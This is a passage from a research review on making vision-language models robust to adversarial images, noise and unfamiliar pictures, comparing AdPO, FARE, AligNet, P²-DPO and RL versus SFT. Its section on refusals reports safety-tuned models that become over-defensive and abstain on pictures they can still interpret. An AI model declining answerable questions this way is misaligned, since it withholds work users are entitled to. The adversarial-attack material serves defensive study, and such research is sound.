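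In a later outside test, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026, *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*) compared AdPO with FARE under a stronger, multi-stage attack. AdPO did better than FARE on clean and attacked pictures, but they describe both as similarly limited under the strongest attacks. They argue that both methods restrict how robust the new encoder can become by keeping it close to the original CLIP so that it still fits existing VLMs.

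Their alternative was an encoder of the same size that other researchers had trained from the start on attacked image-text pairs from the web. They connected it to LLaVA with the usual training, and in one version they also used attacked images while training the rest of the VLM. The results below for attacked images use the multi-stage attack with changes of up to eight steps. Caption results are CIDEr scores averaged over two datasets, and question results are accuracy averaged over four.

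| Encoder in LLaVA | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked | POPE F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6 | 0.0 | 86.4 |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 | 77.1 |
| Web-trained on attacked pictures | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 | 83.4 |
| Same, plus adversarial training of the VLM | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4 | 30.2 | 84.8 |

The web-trained encoder was trained without a preference loss and was far more robust than FARE. Its CIDEr score on clean captions fell by about four points, compared with nearly 13 for FARE. The training data seem to matter most, as they do for CLIP's robustness to natural distribution shifts.

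A model can also become more resistant to adversarial images while becoming less resistant to hallucination. FARE made LLaVA much harder to attack but lowered its F1 on ordinary yes/no questions about objects by nine points (the POPE column).

Adversarial training failed when Malik and colleagues applied it to LLaVA with the standard CLIP encoder. The captioning score fell from 100.3 to 54.8 on clean images and stayed at zero on attacked ones. By default, they updated only the language model and the layer connecting it to the encoder, so the fragile image features did not change. This supports AdPO's choice to train the encoder.

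They also found a defence that needs much less compute, which is to add random noise to each picture before an undefended LLaVA processes it. This raised the model's performance under attack from near zero to about the level of the robust models, with little loss on clean pictures. The noise still worked against an attacker who expected it, but not against one with full knowledge of the defence.

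### Noise and blur

Ordinary image damage, such as blur, can lower a model's accuracy without an attacker. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) lists the most harmful kinds for several recent VLMs on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of exam-style questions with images. At high severity, zoom blur lowered the accuracy of InternVL3.5-8B by 12.3 points and that of Gemma3-12B by 9.9. But Gemma3-12B lost more accuracy from mild glass blur (8.9 points) than from moderate glass blur (4.6 points), so more severe damage isn't always worse.

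Accuracy can also hide some of the harm. In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 13 VLMs with 19 kinds of image damage and found that mild damage sometimes raised accuracy. Some answers changed from wrong to right, but these changes were unstable, and the models' probabilities for the answer options became less reliable. The researchers therefore track questions the model initially got right separately from those it initially got wrong. A small rise in accuracy on blurred pictures after preference tuning would need the same check.

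Both benchmarks compare only finished models. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *P²-DPO*, use preference pairs to target noise directly. A VLM answers a question about a noisy copy of a picture, and that answer becomes the rejected one. To write the chosen answer, the method combines the model's scores for each possible next token with the clean picture, $z_{\text{clean}}$, and with the noisy one, $z_{\text{noisy}}$:

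$$z = (1+\lambda)\,z_{\text{clean}} - \lambda\,z_{\text{noisy}}$$

If "plate" scores 2.0 with the clean picture and 1.0 with the noisy one, while "fork" scores 1.9 with both, then with $\lambda = 1$ the formula raises "plate" to 3.0 and leaves "fork" at 1.9. It therefore favours words that depend on details the noise destroyed. A second kind of pair uses a close-up of the important region for the chosen answer and an image with that region partly erased for the rejected one.

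No human or judge model chooses between the answers. The method filters pairs by the answers' fluency and the gap between their probabilities, so a confident mistake about the clean picture can become a chosen answer. Zhang, Li and colleagues report better results than methods trained on human feedback, and better robustness to degraded pictures. But the method uses noisy pictures to help create the training pairs, so the improvement on noise could come from that exposure rather than from the preference loss.

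SFT with the same noise would be a fair comparison and is easy to set up. *Revisiting Visual Understanding in Multimodal Reasoning through a Lens of Image Perturbation* (2025) shows how to apply the same changes to training images in SFT, DPO and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. In all three, the model has to produce the correct answer from the altered image.

Preference pairs with damaged pictures could work against robustness. *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (2025) introduces Image-DPO, which, like the loss that mDPO adds, compares pictures instead of answers. One picture in each pair is a blurred, pixelated or edited copy of the other. LLaVA-7B did better on the paper's benchmarks when tuned this way than with ordinary DPO on answers or with the RLHF-V data. But the loss rewards the model for assigning the correct answer a lower probability when the picture is blurred. That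 should help the model rely on the image, and might also make it less likely to name a dog that is still easily recognizable in a blurry photograph.

A good test would follow one model through training. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) does this for reinforcement learning by testing saved versions of reasoning models on both ordinary and misleading prompts. It raises the concern that reinforcement learning narrows the range of answers a model gives and could make it overconfident.

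### Refusals that look like robustness

A model that already scores badly on clean images has little room to score worse on noisy ones. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025) give a clear example in *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models*. They used SFT, not preference tuning, to make three VLMs safer. One dataset, VLGuard, contains harmful requests and safe replies. Their own dataset, Robust-VLGuard, has 2,000 safety instructions and 4,467 general ones, and they added random noise to most of the training images. The table shows scores on MM-Vet, where GPT-4 grades the answers.

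| Model and training data | Clean | Noisy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | 59.9 | 54.4 | 5.5 |
| with VLGuard | 42.9 | 42.6 | 0.3 |
| with Robust-VLGuard | 56.2 | 52.5 | 3.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 33.0 | 31.3 | 1.7 |
| with VLGuard | 28.8 | 29.8 | −1.0 |
| with Robust-VLGuard | 30.3 | 29.8 | 0.5 |
| MiniGPT-4-13B | 26.7 | 24.0 | 2.7 |
| with VLGuard | 17.5 | 17.6 | −0.1 |
| with Robust-VLGuard | 26.9 | 27.3 | −0.4 |

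After tuning on VLGuard, InternVL2 scored 11.8 points lower on noisy pictures than the original model did, although adding noise barely lowered its score. Wang, Zuo and colleagues describe the tuned model as over-defensive. Even with noise in the training pictures, InternVL2 and LLaVA did slightly worse on noisy pictures than before tuning, and only MiniGPT-4 improved. The tuning did make InternVL2 safer. With noisy pictures, the share of prompts that led it to write something toxic fell from 57.2% to 39.9% with VLGuard and to 34.5% with Robust-VLGuard.

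Refusals can distort error rates in the same way. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 blurred pictures right and 30 wrong. After tuning, it gets 55 right and 15 wrong and declines to answer the other 30. On a test that counts only wrong answers, its errors would fall by half, although it now gives 15 fewer correct answers.

In *When Safety Overrides Vision*, Gupta and Chakraborty (2026) found that models can decline to answer even when they can make out the picture. They gave three VLMs the same pictures and questions twice, once normally and once with an instruction to abstain if the answer was uncertain or not clearly visible. On VQAv2, the instruction raised Qwen3-VL-8B's abstention rate from zero to 0.32 and Phi-3-Vision's from 0.07 to 0.44. (The paper labels these as percentages, but they appear to be fractions.) Many of the declined questions were about objects the models had identified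 correctly without the instruction.

To check whether the image still affected the reply, they corrupted it and measured how much the score of the reply's first word changed. The score changed even when the model abstained, so the image was still having an effect. When they then suppressed the internal activity pattern associated with refusing, the models went back to answering from the image.

The cautious instruction caused these refusals on undamaged pictures. Gupta and Chakraborty didn't compare models before and after preference tuning. If annotators prefer "I can't tell" to a risky guess, tuning could teach the model the same caution, and it would then decline to answer more often on blurred or attacked pictures that it could still interpret.

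## Does learning from human judgements of images help on unfamiliar pictures?

Some researchers ask people to compare pictures rather than written answers. In one common task, a person looks at three pictures and picks the odd one out. Given a lizard, a dog and a fern, most people would probably pick the fern.

Learning from human judgements of images differs from preference tuning because nobody says which answer is better, so a model has no writing style to copy. The training data are still human comparisons, without correct labels. Researchers use these comparisons to tune image encoders, which VLMs depend on, then test the encoders on labelled pictures. If human comparisons can make a model more robust, the effect should be easier to find here.

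### How AligNet works

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, describe a method called AligNet. It starts from THINGS, a dataset of 4.7 million odd-one-out choices that 12,340 people made about photographs of 1,854 objects. To predict a choice among pictures $i$, $j$ and $k$, the method computes a similarity $S$ for each pair, the inner product of the two embeddings. The probability that a person finds $a$ and $b$ the most alike, and so rejects the third picture, is

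$$p_{ab} = \frac{e^{S_{ab}}}{e^{S_{ij}} + e^{S_{ik}} + e^{S_{jk}}}$$

This extends the Bradley-Terry formula from two options to three. Suppose an encoder gives the lizard and the fern a similarity of 2, the lizard and the dog 1, and the dog and the fern 0. The formula gives a 67% chance that the dog is the odd one out. These numbers are invented, but an ordinary ImageNet classifier made a similar mistake, giving lizards embeddings close to those of some plants because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds.

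The first step is to fit a teacher to the human choices, using a large SigLIP model that learned from image-text pairs much as CLIP did. Muttenthaler and colleagues leave its encoder unchanged and learn a matrix $W$ and a vector $b$ that turn each embedding $x$ into $Wx + b$. They fit these to estimated probabilities instead of single choices, so that the teacher also learns which triplets people disagree about. The fitting raised the teacher's agreement with people from 44.2% to 61.7%. Guessing would get 33%, and no model can get more than about 67% because people's choices are inconsistent.

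The teacher then labels triplets of new pictures. Muttenthaler and colleagues cluster ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs by the teacher's embeddings. They draw ten million triplets, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another, and record the teacher's three probabilities for each triplet. No person judges these triplets, so the labels are pseudo-labels, a model's predictions of what people would choose.

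Finally, other encoders, the students, learn to reproduce the teacher's probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{\{a,b\}} q_{ab} \log \frac{q_{ab}}{p_{ab}}\Big] + \lambda\,\lVert \theta - \theta_{\mathrm{ref}} \rVert^2$$

Here $q_{ab}$ is the teacher's probability for a pair, $p_{ab}$ is the student's, and the sum runs over the three pairs in a triplet. The second term keeps the student's parameters $\theta$ close to their original values $\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$, much as the drift penalty in RLHF keeps a model's answers close to the reference model's. The students included ImageNet classifiers, the self-supervised DINO encoders, a captioning model called CapPa and a smaller SigLIP.

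### What improved

After tuning, the encoders agreed with people much more often. Muttenthaler and colleagues collected new odd-one-out choices from 473 people, including some about pictures from three quite different categories. On these varied pictures, the encoders matched the majority's choice 35% to 57% of the time before tuning and 66% to 69% after it. A single person matched the majority of the others 62% of the time, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a generative VLM, scored 61%.

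This result measures agreement with annotators, not robustness. To test robustness, Muttenthaler and colleagues froze each encoder, trained a simple classifier on its embeddings and scored it against labels. Training on human judgements raised accuracy for every encoder on all four BREEDS tests, which require recognizing unfamiliar subtypes of familiar categories. It also raised accuracy for all the main encoders on the hard photographs of ImageNet-A, by up to 9.5 points for CapPa. With only one labelled example per category, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons across ten datasets.

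The benefit was smaller on other shifts. Averaged over all encoders, the gain was 5.6 points on ImageNet-A but only 1.8 on the damaged pictures of ImageNet-C and 1.4 on the drawings and sculptures of ImageNet-R. SigLIP got slightly worse on both ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. SigLIP2, a newer and stronger version, gained almost nothing on the ImageNet variants and sometimes lost accuracy, although it still improved on most of the BREEDS and few-example tests.

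Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures with corrected labels rose by 1.5 points on average, so part of the gain on shifted pictures may reflect a generally better encoder. The larger gain on ImageNet-A suggests that this isn't the whole explanation, but Muttenthaler and colleagues don't report effective robustness.

The AligNet paper compares AligNet with adversarial training and finds the two about equally good. Matching adversarial training means little on ImageNet-A, where the adversarially trained classifier scored 8.8%, below the 11.3% of an ordinary one. The classifier tuned with AligNet scored 15.2%. On ImageNet-R, adversarial training was ahead by 50.7% to 40.2%. The comparison also lists 72.3% on ImageNet-C for the AligNet classifier and 34.3% for the ordinary one, but the 34.3% comes from another group's survey. A jump of 38 points is hard to reconcile with an average gain of 1.8,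 so the two ImageNet-C figures were probably scored differently.

### How much of the gain comes from people?

AligNet combines human choices with a strong teacher, a method for picking triplets and more training on ImageNet photographs, any of which could help. To isolate the effect of the human choices, Muttenthaler and colleagues repeated the procedure with a teacher they had not fitted to those choices. The table shows how often, in percent, three of the students then agreed with people on THINGS.

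| Encoder | Before tuning | Teacher without human data | Teacher with human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classifier (ViT-B) | 34.9 | 47.5 | 60.5 |
| DINOv2 | 51.2 | 49.5 | 62.1 |
| SigLIP | 43.2 | 46.4 | 62.5 |

The human data clearly matter for agreement with people, but much less for accuracy with one labelled example per category. The human-fitted teacher gave better results in 80 of 110 combinations of encoder and dataset. This advantage was statistically reliable but small compared with the total gain. Muttenthaler and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement on these tests comes from the teacher and the distillation.

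The paper reports this control only for the one-example tests, so readers can't tell how much the human choices contributed to the results on BREEDS or ImageNet-A, which bear most directly on robustness.

Random triplets worked substantially worse than triplets drawn from clusters. Triplets with two pictures from one ImageNet category and one from another worked just as well as those from clusters. Much of the useful information may therefore be about which pictures belong together, and labels can supply that without anyone judging similarity.

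Having many human choices is also not enough. Muttenthaler and colleagues tuned two of the encoders directly on THINGS, without the teacher or the ImageNet triplets. In almost every setting they tried, one-example accuracy on ImageNet fell below that of the untuned encoder. Even on THINGS, these encoders agreed with people less than the encoders tuned with AligNet did, which suggests that they had overfitted to the 1,854 photographs.

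The BREEDS gains may also overstate how much AligNet helps on unfamiliar pictures, because its triplets come from the whole ImageNet training set, which includes the subtypes that BREEDS treats as unfamiliar. AligNet has therefore probably already trained the encoder on the "unfamiliar" breeds of dog, for example, using a teacher model that places them near other dogs. BREEDS seems to test almost exactly what the encoder learns from the triplets. An encoder that started from random weights and trained only on AligNet's triplets did as well as the pretrained students on two of the four BREEDS tests, but it reached only about 27% on ImageNet with one example per category, compared with 56% for a SigLIP model of the same size.

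The teacher's own encoder improved on BREEDS when it trained on the AligNet labels, and some students outperformed it on one test. A stronger teacher can't explain these results, and Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest that the human part of the labels plays the larger role. The extra training on ImageNet photographs could also explain them. A BREEDS test of the version trained without human data would help decide between these two explanations.

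The human data did change what the encoders treat as similar. Muttenthaler and colleagues picked 200 pairs of pictures on which the encoders with and without human data disagreed most, and asked 49 people how similar the content of each pair was. The ratings correlated at 0.64 with the similarities from the human-aligned encoder and at −0.12 with those from the other. The encoder without human data often gave distant embeddings to two pictures of the same kind of object, apparently because one was black and white or pixelated. The small gains on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R are rather disappointing, since one would expect an encoder that disregards such differences to do much better on damaged pictures and drawings.

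### Judgements about pose, layout and colour

*When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?* (Sundaram, Fu and colleagues, 2024) used finer judgements of similarity, from a dataset called NIGHTS. Several of the researchers had earlier helped to collect it for DreamSim, an image-similarity measure. NIGHTS has 20,000 triplets of computer-generated pictures, and for each one people chose which of two variations looked more like a reference picture. The three pictures show roughly the same thing but differ in pose, layout, colour or the number of objects. The dataset includes only triplets on which all six to ten raters agreed.

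The loss compares two distances, one from the reference to the variation people chose ($d_w$) and one to the variation they rejected ($d_l$):

$$\mathcal{L} = \max\big(0,\; 0.05 - (d_l - d_w)\big)$$

If the chosen picture is at distance 0.30 and the rejected one at 0.32, the loss is 0.03. Once the gap reaches 0.05, the loss is zero and the triplet stops influencing the encoder, whereas DPO's loss never quite reaches zero.

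Tuning on NIGHTS helped with several tasks that have little to do with ranking pictures by similarity. Counting errors fell in 35 of 36 comparisons across six encoders and three datasets. CLIP's average error in counting simple shapes fell from 1.09 to 0.81. The encoders also got better at matching a shopper's photograph of a garment to the shop's picture of it, although the two differ in lighting, background and pose. CLIP's first choice was right 8.6% of the time, up from 4.6%.

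Sundaram and colleagues tested depth estimation on unfamiliar pictures. They trained a small model on the encoders' features to estimate distances in indoor scenes, then evaluated it on a different collection. Tuning the encoders on NIGHTS improved all six measures with DINO features, but with DINOv2 features it improved three and worsened three.

Tuning on human judgements made encoders worse at classifying natural photographs. Sundaram and colleagues suggest this is because pictures that look alike may belong to different categories, such as two species of flower, and an encoder that places them closer together makes them harder to tell apart. They also found that tuning for too long can harm performance.

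To test whether any extra training would have helped, the researchers tuned encoders on three other sets of triplets, each the same size as NIGHTS. One had human judgements of distorted image patches, such as blurred or recoloured ones, one had human judgements from THINGS, and one was built from ImageNet labels. THINGS made the encoders worse at counting and garment matching, and the other two sets changed little, so the benefit depended on NIGHTS in particular. Exposure to generated pictures is unlikely to explain it, because SynCLR had already trained on generated pictures and still improved.

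None of these controls keeps the NIGHTS pictures but replaces the human judgements with a model's. The pictures are unusual because they vary pose and number of items while keeping the same subject, and this may have mattered as much as the human judgements.

### Starting from human judgements

Both methods tune an encoder after its main training. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reverse the order in *Beginning with You*. They first train the image encoder of a new CLIP model on NIGHTS for about three GPU-hours, then train the whole model on 15 million captioned photographs. The comparison model gets the same main training but starts it from random weights. The table shows accuracy in percent, without further training on the test categories.

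| Test | Random start | Start from NIGHTS |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 15.1 | 18.9 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 8.3 | 13.1 |
| ImageNet-A | 4.0 | 5.3 |
| ImageNet-R | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| ObjectNet | 5.5 | 7.3 |

The model that started from NIGHTS did better on 23 of 29 classification datasets, including every shifted version of ImageNet. But it also did better on ordinary ImageNet, so the gains on shifted pictures may not be evidence of robustness. Both models are also far less accurate than the original CLIP, and the benefit of starting from NIGHTS may disappear in stronger models trained on more data.

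Hu and colleagues also didn't try starting from triplets that no person had judged, and any sensible early training might beat random weights. They don't report repeated runs either. The gain on ImageNet was 3.8 points, and they warn in their introduction that a lucky or unlucky random start can change ImageNet accuracy by several points.

Their most striking result came from training on the human judgements last, when they gave the comparison model's image encoder eight more passes through NIGHTS. The model's agreement with people on new NIGHTS triplets reached 91%, but its accuracy on the classification tests fell almost to chance. It ranked the right caption first for 14.2% of COCO photographs before this step and 1.3% afterwards.

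The model clearly got closer to its annotators but lost nearly everything else. This probably happened because the image embeddings moved while the text encoder stayed frozen, so pictures no longer matched their captions. Afzali and colleagues' penalty on clean images guards against this kind of drift. The main tests of AligNet and of Sundaram and colleagues' encoders wouldn't reveal it because they use only image features.

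### Do better classifiers agree less with people?

The best classifiers are often not the ones that agree most with people, though one might expect them to be if seeing as people do made models better at recognition. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) found that larger ImageNet models were more accurate but not consistently closer to human similarity judgements.

Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?*, report that more accurate image classifiers were less aligned with human perception. They tested models from a public collection of more than 50,000 classifiers with different sizes and training settings. For each model, they compared the embeddings of 25 pictures with those of distorted copies, using 24 kinds of distortion at five strengths. A model is well aligned by their measure if its embeddings move most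 for the distortions that people find most noticeable. Larger models were less aligned, as were models trained longer on the same pictures or with stronger augmentation (random changes to the training pictures) or regularization, although these choices usually improve classification. Using ten times as many different training pictures made almost no difference to alignment.

The conflict with AligNet is smaller than it looks, because the two measures test different things. A person can see that a photograph of a dog is noisy and still call it a dog. A good classifier should give the noisy copy nearly the same embedding as the original, and augmentation trains it to do so. That lowers its alignment with human ratings of noise but may be what makes it robust. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues also compared alignment only with accuracy on ordinary ImageNet, so the trade-off they found doesn't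 directly concern shifted pictures.

AligNet gives some evidence that larger models needn't agree less with people when they are trained for agreement. Before tuning, the smallest of three ImageNet classifiers agreed with people most on THINGS (39.3%, compared with 34.8% for the largest). After tuning, the largest agreed most. Its accuracy with ten examples per category also rose the most, by 8.3 points, compared with 2.4 for the smallest.

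"Alignment with people" is therefore too vague to predict robustness. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) makes a similar distinction in studying how easily people can interpret a model's features. Agreement with people about broad categories was associated with more interpretable features, but agreement about fine visual detail was not.

People's judgements also change with context. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with pictures of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. A model that ignores context picks the dog as the odd one out, since the other two are vehicles, but people who were shown a deer as context picked the canoe. Taking context into account improved predictions of such choices by up to 15%, even with encoders that AligNet had already tuned. An encoder with one fixed embedding per picture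 can only learn an average of these judgements, which may not suit the task.

### From encoders to generative models

No published study appears to test a generative VLM built on a human-aligned encoder on distribution-shifted pictures. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested Gemini only on how often it agreed with people, and Born and colleagues leave VLMs to future work.

The closest experiment used OpenFlamingo, a VLM that can learn from examples in its prompt. For each test picture, Sundaram and colleagues used an encoder to find the three most similar labelled pictures and added them to the prompt. OpenFlamingo classified pictures more accurately when a human-aligned encoder chose the examples, even for unusual images such as eye scans and scenes from a computer game. This shows that human-aligned encoders can find more helpful examples. Because OpenFlamingo's own encoder stayed the same,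 the experiment doesn't show whether a VLM would interpret unfamiliar pictures better with a human-aligned encoder inside it.

Song and colleagues showed with encoders from DPO that better image features can carry over to a new VLM. AligNet may help less because it trains one summary embedding per picture, whereas generative VLMs usually take in separate features for many small patches. Sundaram and colleagues had to add patch features to their own training before testing depth and segmentation. SigLIP2, the encoder family that Song and colleagues used, also gained little or nothing from AligNet on the ImageNet variants.

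The experiment would be fairly easy, because Muttenthaler and colleagues have released their tuned encoders. Researchers could build three LLaVA-style models, one with the original SigLIP, one with the AligNet version and one with a version tuned with the teacher but no human data, and train them identically. Testing them on questions about ObjectNet's oddly placed household objects would show whether the human choices help a model that writes answers, and the third model would show whether the teacher alone could have done the same.

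## Is it the preferences or the training method that generalizes?

Most of AligNet's gain with few labels came from its teacher and its training procedure, and only a small part came from the human choices. Preference tuning of generative VLMs raises the same question, because RLHF both adds a signal from annotators and replaces imitation of fixed answers with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and learns from their scores. If reinforcement learning improves results on unfamiliar pictures even when a program computes the scores, the preferences may account for little of the gain.

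### Reinforcement learning without preferences

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) used verifiable rewards, which a program computes by checking the answer. In their card task, a VLM sees four playing cards and must combine their numbers into an equation that equals 24. With a 2, a 3, a 4 and a king, which counts as 10, one solution is 10 + 2 × (3 + 4). A correct equation earns 5 points, a valid equation with the wrong total loses 1, and one with numbers that aren't on the cards loses 2. In their navigation task, the model follows written directions through street photographs and earns a point for each correct move.

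They trained Llama 3.2 Vision with SFT first, then with either more SFT or reinforcement learning, using equal computing power. To change the visuals, they trained on black cards and tested on red ones, or trained on New York streets and tested on routes from cities around the world. In separate runs they changed the rules, making face cards worth 11, 12 and 13 instead of 10, or replacing compass directions with "left" and "right". The table shows success in percent, except that the last row counts single moves.

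| Change at test time | Starting model | More SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cards | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Other cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |
| New card values | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| New direction words | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

Reinforcement learning helped and SFT hurt in every row. The test with other cities has only 18 routes, so its scores correspond to 3 completed routes for the starting model, 2 for the SFT version and 14 for the reinforcement learning version. The gain of 11 routes is far beyond chance, but SFT's decline of one route could be chance.

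Chu and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning made the model better at reading the cards, while SFT made it worse. They describe the improvement as a by-product, but the reward subtracts 1.5 points when the model misreads the cards, so the training directly targeted card reading.

SFT also did badly on the kind of card images it had trained on. The researchers tried ten more SFT runs with different learning rates and different parts of the model frozen, and none exceeded 30%. They suspect that SFT fit the many words of reasoning in each answer at the expense of the few that name the cards. The card results therefore compare a model that learned the task with one that mostly didn't, so they are weak evidence about whether a learned skill transfers.

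The test format may also have favoured reinforcement learning. The model could try each set of cards up to five times, with feedback after each failure. It had practised this during reinforcement learning, whereas the SFT examples contained only correct first attempts. In a text-only version, SFT on transcripts with mistakes and feedback still lowered performance under new rules, so lack of practice isn't the whole explanation.

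Reinforcement learning also needs SFT here. In the text version, every run that skipped the first round of SFT failed, because the model rambled and rarely produced an answer the program could score. Starting from a model with far too much SFT also failed, because reinforcement learning could not restore its performance under new rules.

Results are similar for vision-language-action models, which turn pictures and instructions into robot movements. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an earlier study in which success on shifted scenes was about 75% after reinforcement learning and 55% after SFT. On familiar scenes it was 94% and 78%, so most of the 20-point lead on shifted scenes matched a 16-point lead on familiar ones. When the 2026 paper repeated both kinds of training, its SFT model did better than the earlier study's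 but still clearly worse than the model trained with reinforcement learning.

### Better data for SFT

Three replies to Chu and colleagues argue that SFT can generalize well if its training data are better.

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, studied text versions of the card game and of Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. After SFT, Qwen2.5-7B solved 98% of the Sokoban puzzles with the usual commands, but none when the instructions told it to write 1, 2, 3 and 4 for up, down, left and right. When the researchers gave it the new instructions but accepted only the old commands, it solved 93%. The model could still solve the puzzles, but it had learned to ignore the part of the prompt that never changed in training.

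To remedy this, they named the four moves with random words in every training example. Success with unseen names rose to 84–92%, compared with 55–76% for reinforcement learning. This training gets the model used to changed names, so the test is easier than the one Chu and colleagues set.

However, varied prompts did not fix the original card problem. With face cards worth 11, 12 and 13, the success rate was only 6% to 7%, probably because the model had not been trained on arithmetic with numbers that large. The success rate rose to 89% when the training answers also contained worked reasoning, compared with 76% to 80% for reinforcement learning. But the worked reasoning came from a model trained with reinforcement learning on the same game, so the successful SFT model still depended on reinforcement learning.

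Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, worked with VLMs and unfamiliar pictures, which makes theirs the most relevant reply. They start from the way GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, scores answers. The model writes a group of answers to one question, and each answer's reward $r_i$ becomes an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

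Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If two of eight answers are right and earn 1 point each, the right ones get an advantage of about 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. GRPO therefore skips questions that are currently too hard for the model, while SFT trains on them as much as on any other.

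Lu and colleagues applied a similar filter to SFT. They had Qwen2.5-VL answer each training question eight times, removed the questions it always got wrong, and ran ordinary SFT on the rest. They trained one set of models to name objects in ImageNet photographs and another to locate a described object. Ref-L4 and Lisa test the second skill with new kinds of pictures and descriptions. The table gives percent accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter version.

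| Version | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | Ref-L4 | Lisa | Average of the four shifted tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.3 | 57.3 | 41.1 | 69.3 | 68.7 | 59.1 |
| SFT on everything | 93.7 | 49.6 | 39.1 | 72.2 | 69.6 | 57.6 |
| GRPO | 90.8 | 51.4 | 43.7 | 71.6 | 71.3 | 59.5 |
| SFT without hard questions | 91.4 | 55.9 | 44.6 | 73.4 | 70.5 | 61.1 |

Filtered SFT beat GRPO by 1.6 points on average. (The paper reports a lead of 2.6 points, but its average for filtered SFT is a point higher than the average of the scores it lists.) With the smaller, 3-billion-parameter model, filtered SFT led by 1.1 points.

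GRPO's average on shifted data was only 0.4 points above the starting model's, so here reinforcement learning mostly avoided the damage that SFT did. Every tuned version did worse than the starting model on the drawings and sculptures of ImageNet-R, even though all of them gained at least 12 points on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Part of that gain may only come from practice in writing the exact category name that the scoring required.

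Filtering didn't always beat GRPO, either. Most of these experiments trained a small set of added parameters. When Lu and colleagues updated the whole 3-billion-parameter model, GRPO scored 50.6% on ImageNet-R, while SFT on medium-difficulty questions scored 45.0%.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that SFT usually gets too few answers for a fair comparison with reinforcement learning. In text-only experiments, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning. Reinforcement learning used eight answers to each mathematics problem, while ordinary SFT used one. Reinforcement learning raised the model's average score on the other kinds of reasoning from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT fell short of that score with one answer per problem, came close with as many correct answers as reinforcement learning had seen, and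 matched it with as many answers in total.

Some of SFT's apparent failure may be due to how the model formats its answers. After SFT on one answer per problem from a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam where guessing among the usual ten options gets about 10%. A model that scores so far below guessing is probably not giving its answers in the expected form.

Hou and colleagues think larger training sets help because they include rare ways of solving a problem. They prove a version of this for a highly simplified model in which each question has $K$ correct methods, one common and the others rare. If $p$ is a method's share of the training answers, SFT handles new problems that need that method almost perfectly when $p \geq 1/\log K$, but succeeds at most half the time when $p \leq 1/K$. Reinforcement learning handles new problems whichever method they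 need.

With 100 methods, the two thresholds would be about 22% and 1%, though these figures are only a rough guide because the theorem concerns large $K$. At most four methods can each have a 22% share, so the guarantee covers very few. The proof also assumes that reinforcement learning uses the exact expected reward over all correct answers, whereas a real model learns only from the answers it writes. The proof supports the idea that SFT generalizes to methods its data cover well, but provides little evidence about how far reinforcement learning would generalize in practice.

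### Questions that contradict the picture

*Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2025) compared SFT and reinforcement learning on misleading questions. For example, one question asks what colour the ball is in a photograph of a dog surfing, which contains no ball. GPT-4o-mini wrote 20,000 such questions and their answers, and people checked them. For reinforcement learning, a Llama model gave each answer +1 if it agreed in meaning with the reference answer and −1 otherwise, so the reward didn't depend on anyone choosing between two answers.

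The table shows the percentage of answers that accepted the false premise, as judged by GPT-4o. The figures after training are averages of three runs.

| Model | Before | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 83.6 | 52.3 | 29.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 67.0 | 42.8 | 31.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 40.6 | 32.8 | 16.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 48.0 | 32.0 | 20.5 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 70.6 | 70.3 | 57.2 |

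Reinforcement learning did best for every model, using a tenth as many training questions as SFT, but its results varied more between runs. When Llama was the judge, reinforcement learning beat SFT by only 5 points for Qwen2-VL-7B, less than the standard deviation of 5.6 between reinforcement learning runs.

The training and test questions come from a random split of one collection (18,000 for training and 2,000 for testing), so both methods were tested on the same kind of question used in training. Every question has a false premise, so a model that always objected would get a perfect score. However, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues also checked nine ordinary benchmarks, and Qwen2-VL-7B's scores changed little on most of them, which is evidence that it hadn't simply learned to object.

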